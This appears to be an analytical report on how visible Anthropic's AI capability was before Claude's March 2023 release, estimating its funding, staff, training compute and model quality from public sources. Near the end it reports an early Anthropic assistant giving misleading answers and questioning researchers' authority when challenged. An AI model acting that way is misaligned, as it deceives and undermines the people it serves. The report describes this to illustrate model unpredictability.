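# How visible Anthropic's AI capability was before Claude: the public record from 2021 to March 2023

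## What Anthropic did from 2021 to March 2023, and what counts as frontier capability

Anthropic is an artificial intelligence company in San Francisco. Former employees of OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, founded it at the start of 2021. It is now best known for Claude, a family of AI models that answer typed requests. The public could first ask for access to Claude on 14 March 2023, when Anthropic published *Introducing Claude* (2023). Anthropic had no product on sale in the roughly two years before that, which this report calls the quiet period. During that time it raised about $700 million in two funding rounds and further money from Google, published research on models that the public could not use, and trained a chatbot that it did not release.

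Could an outsider have worked out, well before March 2023, that Anthropic was among the best AI developers in the world? The question matters to anyone who tracks such developers, especially governments that may want to regulate them and companies that compete with them. Anyone can try a product, but it may launch long after the developer has the capability behind it. OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, and OpenAI (2022) wrote in the launch post that the underlying model came from a series that had finished training early that year. Anthropic's delay was similar. According to *Inside Anthropic*, Perrigo's profile for TIME, Claude finished training in the summer of 2022, some three months before ChatGPT's release and about half a year before its own. An official who counted leading developers by their chatbots at the end of 2022 would therefore have missed Anthropic.

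It turned out to be a large omission. Anthropic raised $81.3 billion when it went public in November 2026, a record according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). *Anthropic IPO is largest in history, overtaking SpaceX* (Combs, 2026) puts the company's value at $1.5 trillion. The IPO is not evidence about 2022, and if anything it makes the evidence from that year harder to judge fairly. Almost any early fact about a company looks like a clue once the company has succeeded, but the same kind of fact may have been just as true of companies that failed.

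### The quiet period, date by date

Accounts differ on when Anthropic began. In a funding announcement of April 2022, Anthropic gave its founding as "the beginning of 2021". SiliconANGLE's *AI research company Anthropic raises $580M in funding* (2022), a news report on that announcement, says the siblings Dario and Daniela Amodei launched the company in 2020. The wiki of the EA Forum, a discussion site popular with people who work on AI risk, gives May 2021, which is when the company announced its existence. The online *Timeline of Anthropic* dates the Amodeis' departure from OpenAI to 2019, which cannot be right for Dario because OpenAI (2020) announced on 29 December 2020 that he was leaving.

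The company's own founding date of 2021 best fits the other evidence. Perrigo reports that Amodei and six senior colleagues resigned in late 2020 and founded Anthropic in early 2021, and the earliest Delaware incorporation document that Willison (2026) mentions is from 2021. The 2020 founding date in some reports is probably the date of the resignations.

The public first heard of Anthropic on 28 May 2021, when it announced a funding round (Anthropic, 2021). By December its researchers had released a paper on a text-based assistant, *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (Askell, Bai and colleagues, 2021). In November 2022, the cryptocurrency exchange of Anthropic's lead investor collapsed nineteen days before ChatGPT appeared, as recounted in *Anthropic*, a magazine retrospective (Singh, 2026).

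| Date | Event | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 29 December 2020 | OpenAI announces that Dario Amodei, its vice president of research, is leaving | OpenAI |
| Early 2021 | Amodei and six former OpenAI colleagues found Anthropic | Perrigo |
| 28 May 2021 | Anthropic announces its first funding round, $124 million | Anthropic |
| December 2021 | Anthropic researchers publish a paper on a general language assistant | Askell and colleagues |
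| 29 April 2022 | Anthropic announces its second round, $580 million | SiliconANGLE |
| Summer 2022 | Anthropic finishes training the first Claude and holds it back | Perrigo |
| 11 November 2022 | FTX, the exchange of the second round's lead investor, collapses | Singh |
| November 2022 | Stanford researchers publish tests that include an Anthropic model | Stanford researchers |
| 30 November 2022 | OpenAI releases ChatGPT | Singh |
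| Late 2022 to March 2023 | Notion, Quora, DuckDuckGo and other partners test Claude privately | Anthropic |
| 3 February 2023 | News of Google's stake in Anthropic and of a cloud-computing deal | *Timeline of Anthropic* |
| 8 March 2023 | Anthropic publishes its views on AI safety | *Timeline of Anthropic* |
| 14 March 2023 | Anthropic releases Claude | Anthropic |

Even the news on the last of these dates was easy to miss, because OpenAI presented GPT-4, its next large model, at the same time. The Decoder's *Anthropic introduces Claude, an AI assistant trained by an AI* described Anthropic's news as a bit lost in the shuffle.

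The early announcements indicated that Anthropic would put research ahead of products at first. OpenAI wrote in December 2020 that Amodei's new project would "probably focus less on product development and more on research". In Anthropic's May 2021 announcement, Amodei said he expected "to concentrate on research in the immediate term", and the company said it would spend the money it had raised on computationally intensive research to develop large-scale AI systems. The lack of a product in 2021 and early 2022 was therefore very little evidence of the quality of Anthropic's models, because the company would have had nothing on sale whether they were excellent or mediocre.

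### From a text predictor to an assistant

A language model is a program that predicts text. Given the start of a passage, it assigns a probability to every token (a word or a fragment of one) that might come next. To write, it picks a likely token, adds it to the passage and predicts again. Its predictions depend on its parameters, which are numbers that start out more or less random and that training adjusts. At each point in a large amount of real text, the program compares its prediction with the token that actually came next, then shifts its parameters slightly to make that token more probable.

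In 2021, people measured other language models against OpenAI's GPT-3. Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020), in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, gave it 175 billion parameters, ten times as many as any earlier model of its type, and trained it on 300 billion tokens. They had reason to expect a larger model to perform better. A few months earlier, Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, had trained many small models and found that prediction error falls along a smooth curve as parameters, data and computing grow. With enough data, doubling the parameters reduces the error by about 5%. The gain is small but dependable, and some of the trends held across more than seven orders of magnitude. A laboratory could therefore estimate how well a much larger model would predict text before paying to train it. An outsider who knows a model's size and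 how much text it was trained on can likewise make a rough guess at its quality without using it.

A language model that predicts text well is still awkward to talk to. It may respond to a question with a list of further questions, because text on the web often continues that way. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) described how OpenAI dealt with this by turning GPT-3 into InstructGPT with the help of 40 contractors.

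1. The contractors wrote good answers to requests, and the researchers trained GPT-3 further on these examples, using about 13,000 prompts. This is a form of instruction tuning, further training that makes a model follow requests.
2. The model produced several answers to each of about 33,000 prompts, and the contractors ranked them. The researchers then trained a second program, the reward model, to predict which answer a contractor would prefer.
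3. The tuned model answered some 31,000 more prompts, the reward model scored the answers, and the researchers adjusted the tuned model towards answers with high scores.

The last two steps, together called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), changed the model a good deal. Contractors preferred the large InstructGPT to plain GPT-3 about 85% of the time, and about 71% of the time when GPT-3's prompt included worked examples. OpenAI trained ChatGPT with nearly the same procedure. The main difference it reported was the addition of conversations in which human trainers wrote both the user's part and the assistant's.

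### How much computing a model takes

Training compute is the total arithmetic that goes into training a model. Researchers count it in floating-point operations (FLOP), each of them one addition or multiplication, and estimate it with a short rule:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

The six comes from Kaplan and colleagues. To predict one token, a model uses each parameter in one multiplication and one addition, which makes two operations. Working backwards from the error to find out how each parameter should change costs about twice as much, so another four. For GPT-3 the sum is

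6 × 175 billion × 300 billion = 3.15 × 10²³ FLOP.

Brown and colleagues report 3.14 × 10²³ operations, because the exact parameter count was 174.6 billion. A machine performing a million billion operations per second would need about ten years to do that many.

The rule is an approximation that researchers still use, and *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (2024) calls it common. It leaves out most of the computation for attention, the mechanism by which a model relates each token to earlier ones. Brown and colleagues put that computation at typically less than 10% of the total for the models they looked at. The rule also covers only a single training run. A company also uses computation for failed runs, trial models and the later work of turning a predictor into an assistant, so its total is larger than the rule suggests.

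Companies publish parameter counts more readily than training compute, but comparing models by parameter count alone can mislead badly. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022) lists two DeepMind models, Gopher with 280 billion parameters and Chinchilla with 70 billion. DeepMind trained Gopher on 325 billion tokens and Chinchilla on 1.34 trillion, so the two runs took almost the same compute, 5.46 × 10²³ FLOP for Gopher and 5.63 × 10²³ for Chinchilla. An outsider who wants to compare an unseen model with others needs both its parameter count and the number of tokens it was trained on.

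### Three senses of frontier capability

"Frontier capability" means being at or near the best in the world at a given date. People use the phrase for at least three things, and distinguishing them resolves much of the disagreement over how visible Anthropic's capability was.

One sense of frontier capability is having the people, money and computing power to train a leading model. Money is the easiest of these to count, but it may not be the hardest to get. *Understanding the Capabilities, Limitations, and Societal Impact of Large Language Models* (2021) records a discussion in which one participant likened work at GPT-3's scale to running a large particle accelerator, with separate groups of specialists to run the experiments, maintain the machines, develop the algorithms and probe the result for problems. Few people had done that work by 2021, and several of them were at Anthropic. The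 GPT-3 paper credits Dario Amodei with having "designed and led the research", and five of the ten people who wrote the scaling-laws paper also co-wrote Anthropic's paper of December 2021. Outsiders can check resources sooner than the other senses of frontier capability, since funding rounds and authors' names tend to become public. But resources don't prove capability, because a well-funded and experienced team can still train a disappointing model or decide not to train a large one.

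A company may instead have a trained model that scores near the best on tests. This is much stronger evidence, but somebody has to run the model, and the score depends on how they run it. On TriviaQA, a general-knowledge test, GPT-3 answered 64.3% of the questions correctly when given only an instruction and 71.2% when the prompt also contained solved examples. Two laboratories that test their own models in different ways can therefore report a gap of that size between equally good models, so a third party's test that uses one method for every model is better evidence than a company's own figures. Whether a score is near the best also depends on the date. GPT-3's training run was at the frontier in 2020, but by 2022 Google had trained a model called PaLM with about eight times the compute, according to *Emergent Abilities*, and a company that matched GPT-3 was no longer level with the leaders.

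Frontier capability can also mean having a finished assistant as good as any in existence. The company with the best model doesn't necessarily have the best assistant. In a study by Ouyang and colleagues, contractors preferred the answers of an InstructGPT with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3 with 175 billion, although training the smaller model's base had taken less than a hundredth of the compute. RLHF at first lowered the model's scores on several standard tests of reading comprehension and translation, even though people liked its answers better. Mixing some of the original text prediction back into the training reversed most of the drop. A high test score therefore doesn't show how good a company's assistant is, and the only sure way to find out is to let people use it.

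Anthropic could have reached each of these at a different time, so evidence that it had the first by May 2021, for example, would not show whether it had the other two.

### Two kinds of outsider

Outsiders' judgments also depended on what information they had. A public outsider has only published material: papers, announcements, news reports and official filings. A well-placed outsider works elsewhere but has private information, perhaps as an investor who has seen a demonstration, a rival's employee with friends at the company, or an invited tester. From late 2022, the staff of Notion, Quora and DuckDuckGo who tried Claude were in that position, but hardly anyone else was. Singh writes that when ChatGPT came out, most of the world had no idea that Anthropic was a competitor.

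Just before the launch, a public outsider could find a good description of the kind of model Anthropic had built, but had no means of trying it. *Transformer models* (2023), a catalogue of language models that appeared in February 2023, a month before Claude's release, has an entry for an "Anthropic Assistant". The entry is based on three of the company's papers and gives a size range (up to 52 billion parameters), the amount of training text, the use of RLHF and a list of applications from general dialogue to help with code. It has "N/A" in place of a link to the model and a licence.

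Facts like these are signals, meaning observable facts that make a hidden one more or less likely. A signal is weaker the more often it would appear even if the hidden fact were false. Many companies without a leading model can raise money or publish a paper about assistants, so either is a weak signal of a finished product. A high score on a test run by someone else is much harder to get without a good model, so it is a stronger signal. A private demonstration may be stronger still, but only for the few people who saw it. A government or rival would have to learn that it took place before using it as evidence.

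## Funding rounds, founders and staff

Anthropic's funding and staff were the first things the public could look up about the company. They bear on frontier capability only in the sense of resources, but they are worth measuring because a company without the money or experience to train a leading model could not have had one, whatever it hinted at in public.

### The two funding announcements

On 28 May 2021, Anthropic announced a $124 million Series A, which is usually a start-up's first large sale of shares to outside investors. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, led the round. The other investors Anthropic named were James McClave, the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and the Center for Emerging Risk Research. A $580 million Series B followed on 29 April 2022, led by Sam Bankman-Fried, chief executive of the cryptocurrency exchange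 FTX. Caroline Ellison, who ran his trading firm Alameda Research, and Nishad Singh, a senior engineer at FTX, also invested. Tallinn, McClave and the Center invested again.

Anthropic's first funding round was already large for a company four or five months old. The Financial Times described it as a record in its headline, *Rebel AI group raises record cash after machine learning schism* (Waters and Kruppa, 2021), though OpenAI had by then taken $1 billion from Microsoft. By the end of April 2022 Anthropic had raised $704 million, the same order of magnitude as Microsoft's investment in OpenAI.

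Anthropic put more emphasis on infrastructure and usability in its 2022 funding announcement than in its 2021 one. In 2021 it planned "computationally-intensive research" and "building prototypes of reliable and steerable AI systems". In 2022 it wanted to build "large-scale experimental infrastructure", and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the company was "gradually assembling the pieces needed to make usable, integrated AI systems". Anthropic also reported that it had developed baseline techniques for making large language models more "helpful and harmless", improved on them with reinforcement learning, and released a dataset so that other laboratories could do something similar. OpenAI had described its InstructGPT procedure earlier that year, so an attentive reader in April 2022 could have recognised this as a method for building an assistant.

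The change in vocabulary was weak evidence of capability, though, because a company with a mediocre model could have written the same sentences. The amount of money raised was harder to fake. Anthropic tied the infrastructure to safety research in both years, and its intention to release systems predated 2022. In May 2021, Amodei's stated goal was to build more capable systems and "then deploy these systems in a way that benefits people". Neither announcement gives a model size, test score, chip count or valuation.

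### Valuations and FTX's half-billion

*Anthropic stock*, a page on Forge, a marketplace for private shares, estimates the missing valuations from certificates of incorporation, the documents in which a company creates new classes of shares. It lists a Series A price of $2.57 a share and a valuation of $623 million including the new money, so the investors bought about a fifth of the company.

Forge lists Anthropic's Series B at $11.23 a share and a valuation of $4.02 billion, but it seems to have merged the April 2022 round with Google's later investment. It dates the round to February 2023, puts the amount at $981.5 million and includes Google among the investors. The announced amount was $580 million, and subtracting the extra $400 million or so from Forge's valuation leaves about $3.6 billion for the original round.

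FTX's shareholding offers a check on that figure. According to Techopedia's *FTX Plans to Sell $1.4B Stake in AI Startup Anthropic*, Alameda held 13.56% of Anthropic once the Series B was complete. If it paid $500 million, the whole company was worth

$500 million ÷ 0.1356 ≈ $3.7 billion.

Techopedia's own figure for the investment is $530 million, which would make it $3.9 billion. The estimates agree well enough.

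| | Series A | Series B |
|---|---|---|
| Announced | 28 May 2021 | 29 April 2022 |
| Amount | $124 million | $580 million |
| Lead investor | Jaan Tallinn | Sam Bankman-Fried |
| Price per share (Forge) | $2.57 | $11.23 |
| Valuation after the round | $623 million | $3.6 billion to $3.9 billion |

Anthropic's value had therefore risen about sixfold in eleven months, before it had a product on sale. The rise may not have reflected the quality of its models. US prosecutors gave a good reason for caution in the US Government's *United States v. Samuel Bankman-Fried* (2023), a letter asking the judge at Bankman-Fried's trial to keep Anthropic's rising value from the jury. They argued that venture valuations rest on highly speculative revenue projections. Their example was FTX itself, which investors had valued at about $32 billion in 2022 and whose shares were worth nothing a year later.

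The Series B valuation also reflected almost entirely one buyer's opinion, since FTX supplied about $500 million of the $580 million, or 86%. Anthropic had named Bankman-Fried as the lead investor without giving his share. The public learned it in November 2022, when FTX collapsed and a leaked balance sheet listed $500 million for Anthropic.

The sources disagree on when FTX invested. The prosecutors put the investment in April 2022. Unchained, a cryptocurrency news site, reported from a court motion by FTX's bankruptcy managers that FTX's subsidiary paid in October 2021, and ABI's *FTX Gets Bankruptcy Court Approval to Sell Shares in AI Startup Anthropic* also gives 2021. The best evidence is Clifton Bay Investments' *Purchase and Sale Agreement* (2024), the contract under which the subsidiary later sold most of its shares. Its list of governing documents starts with an "M-SAFE Purchase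 Agreement" of 5 October 2021, which the parties amended on 4 March and 27 April 2022. A SAFE, or simple agreement for future equity, is a contract under which an investor pays first and receives shares when the company next sells some at a fixed price. If the M-SAFE worked this way, FTX committed its money in October 2021 and settled the final terms two days before Anthropic announced the round. The prosecutors would then have given the date of the round rather than the date of the original deal.

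From October 2021 to late April 2022, someone relying on public information would have put Anthropic's funding at $124 million, when the true figure, counting FTX's commitment, was probably about five times that. The timing also affects who could have paid for the withheld Claude. Money that arrived in October 2021 could have covered all of its training, while money that arrived in late April 2022 would have come only a few months before the training ended.

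FTX's collapse also weakened the investment as evidence of Anthropic's capability. Prosecutors alleged that Bankman-Fried had funded it with FTX customers' deposits, and a jury later convicted him of fraud and conspiracy. Someone spending other people's money has less reason to check what he is buying. The investment did turn out well. In March 2024 Clifton Bay agreed to sell 29.5 million Anthropic shares at $30.0045 each, about $884 million in all. But that sale came a year after Claude's release, so its price is little evidence of what anyone knew in 2021.

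### What the money could buy

Training a large model in the quiet period usually meant renting or buying graphics processors (GPUs), and the standard one was Nvidia's A100. Its peak speed in the number format commonly used for training is 312 trillion operations per second. Real training runs reach only part of the peak, because chips wait for data and for one another. Assume a price of $2 for an hour on one GPU, and 40% of peak speed. Then $100 million buys 50 million GPU-hours, and

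50 million × 3,600 seconds × 312 trillion × 0.4 ≈ 2.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP,

about 70 times the training compute of GPT-3.

Both assumptions are reasonable for a large customer, but neither is certain. Amazon's list price for a machine with eight A100s worked out at about $4.10 per GPU-hour on demand, $2.40 with a one-year commitment and $1.45 with a three-year one. As for utilisation, Google's researchers reported about 46% for PaLM and calculated about 21% for GPT-3, which OpenAI had trained on older chips. The result moves a good deal between the extremes:

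| Case | Price per GPU-hour | Share of peak speed | FLOP for $100 million | Multiple of GPT-3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Favourable | $1.45 | 46% | 3.6 × 10²⁵ | about 110 |
| Central | $2.00 | 40% | 2.2 × 10²⁵ | about 70 |
| Unfavourable | $4.10 | 21% | 5.8 × 10²⁴ | about 18 |

Even in the worst case, $100 million was far more than a repeat of GPT-3 required.

It may be more useful to start from known models and estimate what they would have cost to train. On the central assumptions, GPT-3's training run would have taken about 700,000 GPU-hours and cost $1.4 million. PaLM, with eight times the compute, would have cost about $11 million. If experiments and failed runs cost ten times as much as the final run, which is a generous guess, a GPT-3-sized project would have cost about $15 million and a PaLM-sized one about $120 million. Salaries would have added $20 million a year, assuming 40 people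 at $500,000 each.

The Series A alone was comfortably enough to train a model that matched GPT-3 and, even on pessimistic assumptions, about enough to match the largest models of early 2022. After the Series B, lack of money was no longer a plausible reason to doubt that Anthropic could train a leading model. Amodei told Perrigo that Claude 3, which was among the best models in the world in March 2024, cost between $30 million and $300 million to train. Anthropic had raised more than $600 million two years earlier.

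This calculation gives the most computing power Anthropic could have bought, and does not show how much it did buy. Using 50 million GPU-hours in six months would take more than 11,000 A100s running continuously. Divided between parameters and training text in the proportions DeepMind used for Chinchilla, that much computation would train a model of about 430 billion parameters on more than 8 trillion tokens, about six times as many tokens as Chinchilla had. Anthropic also had other research to spend money on, including the reverse engineering of small language models, which its Series B announcement described and which needs far less computing power. An outsider who divided the funding by GPU prices would have learned that Anthropic could afford a frontier model, but would have needed other evidence to tell whether one existed.

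### Philanthropy or a bet on capability

Neither announcement named a conventional venture capital fund. Forge lists several for the Series A, including Boldstart Ventures, SOSV and Y Combinator, and Anthropic's phrase "and others" could include them. But Forge also lists "James Mcclave" and "Jim Mcclave" as separate investors, so its list may contain other mistakes. The investors named in the announcements were mostly wealthy individuals, many with a known interest in the dangers of AI.

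Perrigo reports that several of the early funders had ties to effective altruism, a movement that uses quantitative methods to work out how to do the most good, and whose members were among the first to take catastrophic risks from AI seriously. He counts Moskovitz and Tallinn among the investors affiliated with it, and Bankman-Fried described himself as an effective altruist. The name of the Center for Emerging Risk Research, which according to the EA Forum is now called Polaris Ventures, also suggests a concern with risk. An outsider could therefore have seen the rounds as safety philanthropy carried out by buying shares. crypto.news' *FTX founder Sam Bankman-Fried’s trial day 10* reports that Nishad Singh helped assess Anthropic before FTX invested, and that he wanted to make a separate "investment or donation" of his own. That wording fits the philanthropic reading, because people who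 buy into a software company rarely think of it as a possible donation.

Anthropic's investors received shares in a for-profit company, and the share price had more than quadrupled by the second round. Anthropic is a Delaware public benefit corporation, so it can pay profits to shareholders while pursuing a stated public purpose. Investors who only wanted to fund safety research could have given the money to a university.

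The sums above could buy the same amount of computing power whatever the investors' motives, but money from people worried about AI risk is a weaker endorsement of Anthropic's models, since they might have backed a safety laboratory whose models were merely good enough to study. However, Anthropic's case for safety research depended on large models. It argued in the Series B announcement that its findings on sudden changes in performance showed "the need for studying safety issues at scale". Investors who accepted that argument were paying for large models, even if they had no interest in selling them.

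The same investors also help explain why Anthropic released no product in 2022. A venture fund that had invested half a billion dollars would probably have wanted customers within about a year, but investors who worried about a race to build dangerous systems had less reason to press for a launch. The lack of a product was therefore weaker evidence that Anthropic had no good model than it would have been at an ordinary start-up.

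Professional investors were missing from Anthropic's investor list, and a sceptic could have counted that against the company. The public record from the time doesn't show whether Anthropic had approached them. Such investors did buy in 2024, when they could try Claude for themselves. The buyers of FTX's shares in Anthropic that year included an investment company linked to Mubadala, Abu Dhabi's sovereign wealth fund, as well as the trading firm Jane Street and funds run by Fidelity.

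### The people who left OpenAI

If the computation used to train GPT-3 cost one or two million dollars, many companies could have paid for it. Far fewer knew how to train such a model, so the founders' record is better evidence of Anthropic's capability than the amount of money it had.

Much of that record was public within a week of the first announcement. AI Business' *Eleven OpenAI Employees Break Off to Establish Anthropic, Raise $124 Million* (2021) went through the staff by name on 2 June 2021. Besides Dario and Daniela Amodei, it found nine people who had come from OpenAI:

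- Tom Brown, the lead engineer on GPT-3
- Sam McCandlish, a research lead
- Amanda Askell, a research scientist
- Jack Clark, the policy director and a former technology journalist
- Catherine Olsson, a software engineer
- Tom Henighan, Kamal Ndousse, Benjamin Mann and Nicholas Joseph, members of the technical staff

Most of Anthropic's publicly known employees had left OpenAI in December 2020 or January 2021. The only one who had not worked there was Andrew Jones, the founder of the company Cartograph.ai.

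Sources differ slightly on the number of founders. Perrigo reports that seven people resigned to found the company and seven more followed soon after. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus for its stock market listing, also lists seven co-founders. AI Business presented only the Amodeis as founders and the others as staff. Despite these differences, the important names were available to readers in 2021.

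The GPT-3 paper lists 31 authors, seven of whom are named in the AI Business article: Brown and Mann, who are listed first, and Askell, Henighan, Clark, McCandlish and Dario Amodei. An eighth, Jared Kaplan, was first author on the scaling-laws paper and also co-founded Anthropic. GPT-3 was the best-known language model in the world, and about a quarter of the people credited on its paper had moved to one start-up, including those who had led its research and engineering.

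Anthropic itself publicized its team's earlier work in its Series A announcement, which lists seven subjects, starting with GPT-3. The list also includes scaling laws and "Learning from Human Preferences", the line of research that led to RLHF. The team therefore had experience with both the large text predictors and the human feedback that later went into ChatGPT. The other subjects mostly concern safety and understanding what happens inside a model, so a reader who had taken Anthropic for a small research institute might easily have kept that impression.

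When the founders left, OpenAI kept its code, its data, most of GPT-3's authors and, as AI Business noted, the use of a supercomputer in Microsoft's cloud. An author list also doesn't show who did the indispensable work, and a team that has done something once inside a large organisation may struggle to repeat it outside. Still, the departing group included people who had planned a large training run, built the software for it and predicted how well the model should perform. A start-up without that experience could raise $100 million and waste most of it on failed runs. By June 2021, an outsider relying on public information therefore had good grounds to think that Anthropic could train a model at least as good as GPT-3 if it chose to. It was much less clear whether Anthropic could keep up with Google and DeepMind, which had far more staff and their own computers.

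### Headcount and job advertisements

Anthropic started very small and grew quickly. Its Series B announcement said it had "around 40 people" and planned to expand further that year, and Perrigo reported roughly 50 in the summer of 2022. For dates without a company figure, an outsider could estimate its size by counting the names on its papers, since a small laboratory tends to credit nearly everyone who helped.

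| Date | Figure | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| June 2021 | 12 | Named staff, including the Amodeis (AI Business) |
| December 2021 | 22 | Authors of the paper on a general language assistant |
| April 2022 | 31 | Authors of a paper on a helpful and harmless assistant |
| April 2022 | around 40 | Company statement (Anthropic) |
| Summer 2022 | roughly 50 | Later press profile (Perrigo) |
| December 2022 | 51 | Authors of a paper on training an assistant with written principles |

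In April 2022, the paper listed about three-quarters as many authors as the company's stated headcount. If the proportion was the same in December 2021, the company had about 28 people then. Estimating headcount from author lists is rough, because the lists can include visitors and leave out staff who worked on something else, but it would have shown that Anthropic more than tripled in size in its first year in public view.

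Anthropic's staff of 40 was evidently enough, with the right people, to train a leading model, at least by the standards of 2020. The GPT-3 paper had 31 authors, the same number as Anthropic's paper of April 2022. The high proportion of authors among Anthropic's staff also suggests that it had hardly anyone in sales or customer support, which fits a company that was not yet close to selling anything. An official who ranked AI developers by headcount would have put Anthropic near the bottom, and Perrigo still described it in 2024 as the smallest of the companies building frontier systems.

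In May 2021, Anthropic pointed readers to its job advertisements as a guide to its research agenda. AI Business quoted one that said applicants would join "a single cohesive team on just a few large-scale research efforts", which the company preferred to "smaller and more specific puzzles". This is an unusual way to organise a research laboratory, where people often pursue their own projects and publish separately. It makes sense if the main project is a large model that takes most of the staff and computing budget to train.

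A job advertisement like this is somewhat more trustworthy than a press release, because a company that misdescribes the work attracts the wrong applicants. But it is still a statement of intent, and any ambitious AI start-up could have posted the same one. A careful reader in June 2021 could learn from it that a dozen people, most of them from OpenAI, had $124 million to spend and planned to put nearly all their effort into a few large systems. The first evidence of how those systems performed appeared in a research paper six months later.

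## What Anthropic's research papers disclosed about its models

The first public figures for Anthropic's models appeared in December 2021, when Askell and colleagues described a series of seven, ranging from 13 million to 52 billion parameters and each trained on 400 billion tokens. Over the next fourteen months, Anthropic published more papers on experiments with these models and their successors. A company chooses what it publishes, but researchers normally have to describe the model they experimented on, and several of these papers give both parameter and token counts.

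### A model with 40% of GPT-3's training compute

By the usual rule for training compute, the largest of the seven models took

6 × 52 billion × 400 billion ≈ 1.25 × 10²³ FLOP,

which is 40% of the figure for GPT-3. Readers did not even have to do the sum, because an appendix lists the training compute of every model in the series, with 1.2 × 10²³ for the largest. The small difference is rounding. The same appendix shows that the network had 64 layers, each 8,192 units wide, and it has a formula for the parameter count that works out at

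12 × 64 × 8,192² ≈ 51.5 billion.

On A100 processors at 40% of peak speed, the run would have taken about 280,000 GPU-hours, or twelve days on a thousand processors. At $2 an hour, it would have cost about $560,000, less than half a percent of the $124 million that Anthropic had announced by then. The six smaller models together added about a third to the compute. Askell and colleagues also trained versions of the models on a further 100 billion tokens of Python code, which would still have kept the total below $1 million. Anthropic evidently had far more money than it needed to train its published models. A reader might have guessed that it had larger ones, but the money could also have gone to salaries, failed experiments and hardware contracts.

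By July 2022, Anthropic had trained a second version of its 52-billion-parameter model. *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly et al., 2022) reports that this version had the same architecture and training setup but was trained on 850 billion tokens. That more than doubled the training compute, to 2.65 × 10²³ FLOP, or 84% of GPT-3's.

It is possible to go a step further and estimate how well each model predicted text. In March 2022 the DeepMind researchers who built Chinchilla published a formula for this. For a model with N parameters and D tokens of training text,

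prediction error ≈ 1.69 + 406.4 ÷ N^0.34 + 410.7 ÷ D^0.28.

The 1.69 is the error that no model can avoid, because text is partly unpredictable. The second term shrinks as the model gets larger, and the third shrinks as it is trained on more text. The table applies the formula to both Anthropic models and to four from other laboratories. The compute figures all come from the same rule. The table uses DeepMind's own token counts for Gopher and Chinchilla, which differ slightly from those in *Emergent Abilities*, so the compute figures for those two models also differ slightly.

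| Model | Published | Parameters | Tokens | Training compute (FLOP) | Multiple of GPT-3 | Estimated error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 (OpenAI) | May 2020 | 175 billion | 300 billion | 3.15 × 10²³ | 1.0 | 2.00 |
| Anthropic, first version | December 2021 | 52 billion | 400 billion | 1.25 × 10²³ | 0.4 | 2.01 |
| Gopher (DeepMind) | December 2021 | 280 billion | 300 billion | 5.04 × 10²³ | 1.6 | 1.99 |
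| Chinchilla (DeepMind) | March 2022 | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 5.88 × 10²³ | 1.9 | 1.94 |
| PaLM (Google) | April 2022 | 540 billion | 780 billion | 2.53 × 10²⁴ | 8.0 | 1.92 |
| Anthropic, second version | July 2022 | 52 billion | 850 billion | 2.65 × 10²³ | 0.8 | 1.97 |

DeepMind fitted the formula to its own text and vocabulary, and the other laboratories used different ones, so gaps of 0.01 or 0.02 mean very little. By this estimate, Anthropic's first model is still about level with GPT-3 despite having less than a third of the parameters, and its second is between Gopher and Chinchilla. The reason is that Anthropic used more text relative to model size. OpenAI had trained GPT-3 on 1.7 tokens per parameter, while Anthropic used 7.7 for its first version and 16 for its second, not far below the 20 that DeepMind used for Chinchilla.

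No such formula was available when the paper came out. The scaling laws of 2020 favoured model size over the amount of training text, and they implied that a 52-billion-parameter model would be clearly weaker than GPT-3. Three months later, the new formula implied a better model from the same published numbers, although Anthropic had disclosed nothing new.

On this evidence, Anthropic could match the best model of 2020 by the end of 2021 but was some way behind the leaders in 2022. Training PaLM took twenty times as much compute as training Anthropic's first model and nearly ten times as much as training its second.

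Besides their models' size, Askell and colleagues disclosed details about context length and training data that few companies would publish about a leading model today. The models could take in 8,192 tokens at once, four times as many as GPT-3, which helps in a long conversation. About 10% of the training text was Python code, 55% was heavily filtered web pages and 32% was "internet books", whose source they did not specify. The researchers removed near-duplicates and used each text only once.

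### A prompt that made an assistant

Askell and colleagues used a very simple method to make the general language assistant named in the title of their December paper. Two of them wrote 14 fictional conversations, about 4,600 words in all, in which a polite and accurate assistant helps a person with various tasks. The team put this text in front of whatever the user typed. A model that predicts text tends to continue in the same style, so it answered as the assistant would have.

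The long prompt takes up space and costs computing time at every use. To avoid this, the researchers developed what they called context distillation. They recorded the original model's predictions with the prompt in place, then trained a copy to make the same predictions without it. In symbols, they minimised

D_KL( p₀(X | C) ‖ p(X) ),

where C is the prompt, X is other text, p₀ is the original model, p is the copy, and D_KL (the Kullback–Leibler divergence) measures how far apart two sets of predictions are. The copy behaved much as if the prompt were still there, although contractors slightly preferred the original with its full prompt, about 53% of the time.

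Those contractors talked to two models at once and chose the more helpful and honest answer at each turn. Askell and colleagues used about 6,000 of these choices to calculate how often each model beat the others. The 52-billion-parameter model beat the 200-million-parameter model 84% of the time but beat the 13-billion-parameter model only 55% of the time. The researchers attributed the close result to the contractors, who had only simple instructions and an incentive to finish quickly, rather than to the two largest models being equally capable.

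If that explanation is right, an outside reader with a handful of printed conversations would have had little chance of telling whether Anthropic's assistant was better or worse than a rival's. Even people paid to compare the models side by side could barely tell one from another four times its size.

In February 2022, Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues published one such conversation in *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models*. They asked the 52-billion-parameter assistant to tell them something offensive. It listed offences by other AI systems, including IBM's Watson and Microsoft's chatbot Tay, and got several details wrong. When they asked whether it was sure, it gave misleading answers and questioned their authority. They included the exchange to illustrate how unpredictable such models are, but it also showed an assistant that could hold a fluent conversation nine months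 before ChatGPT was released.

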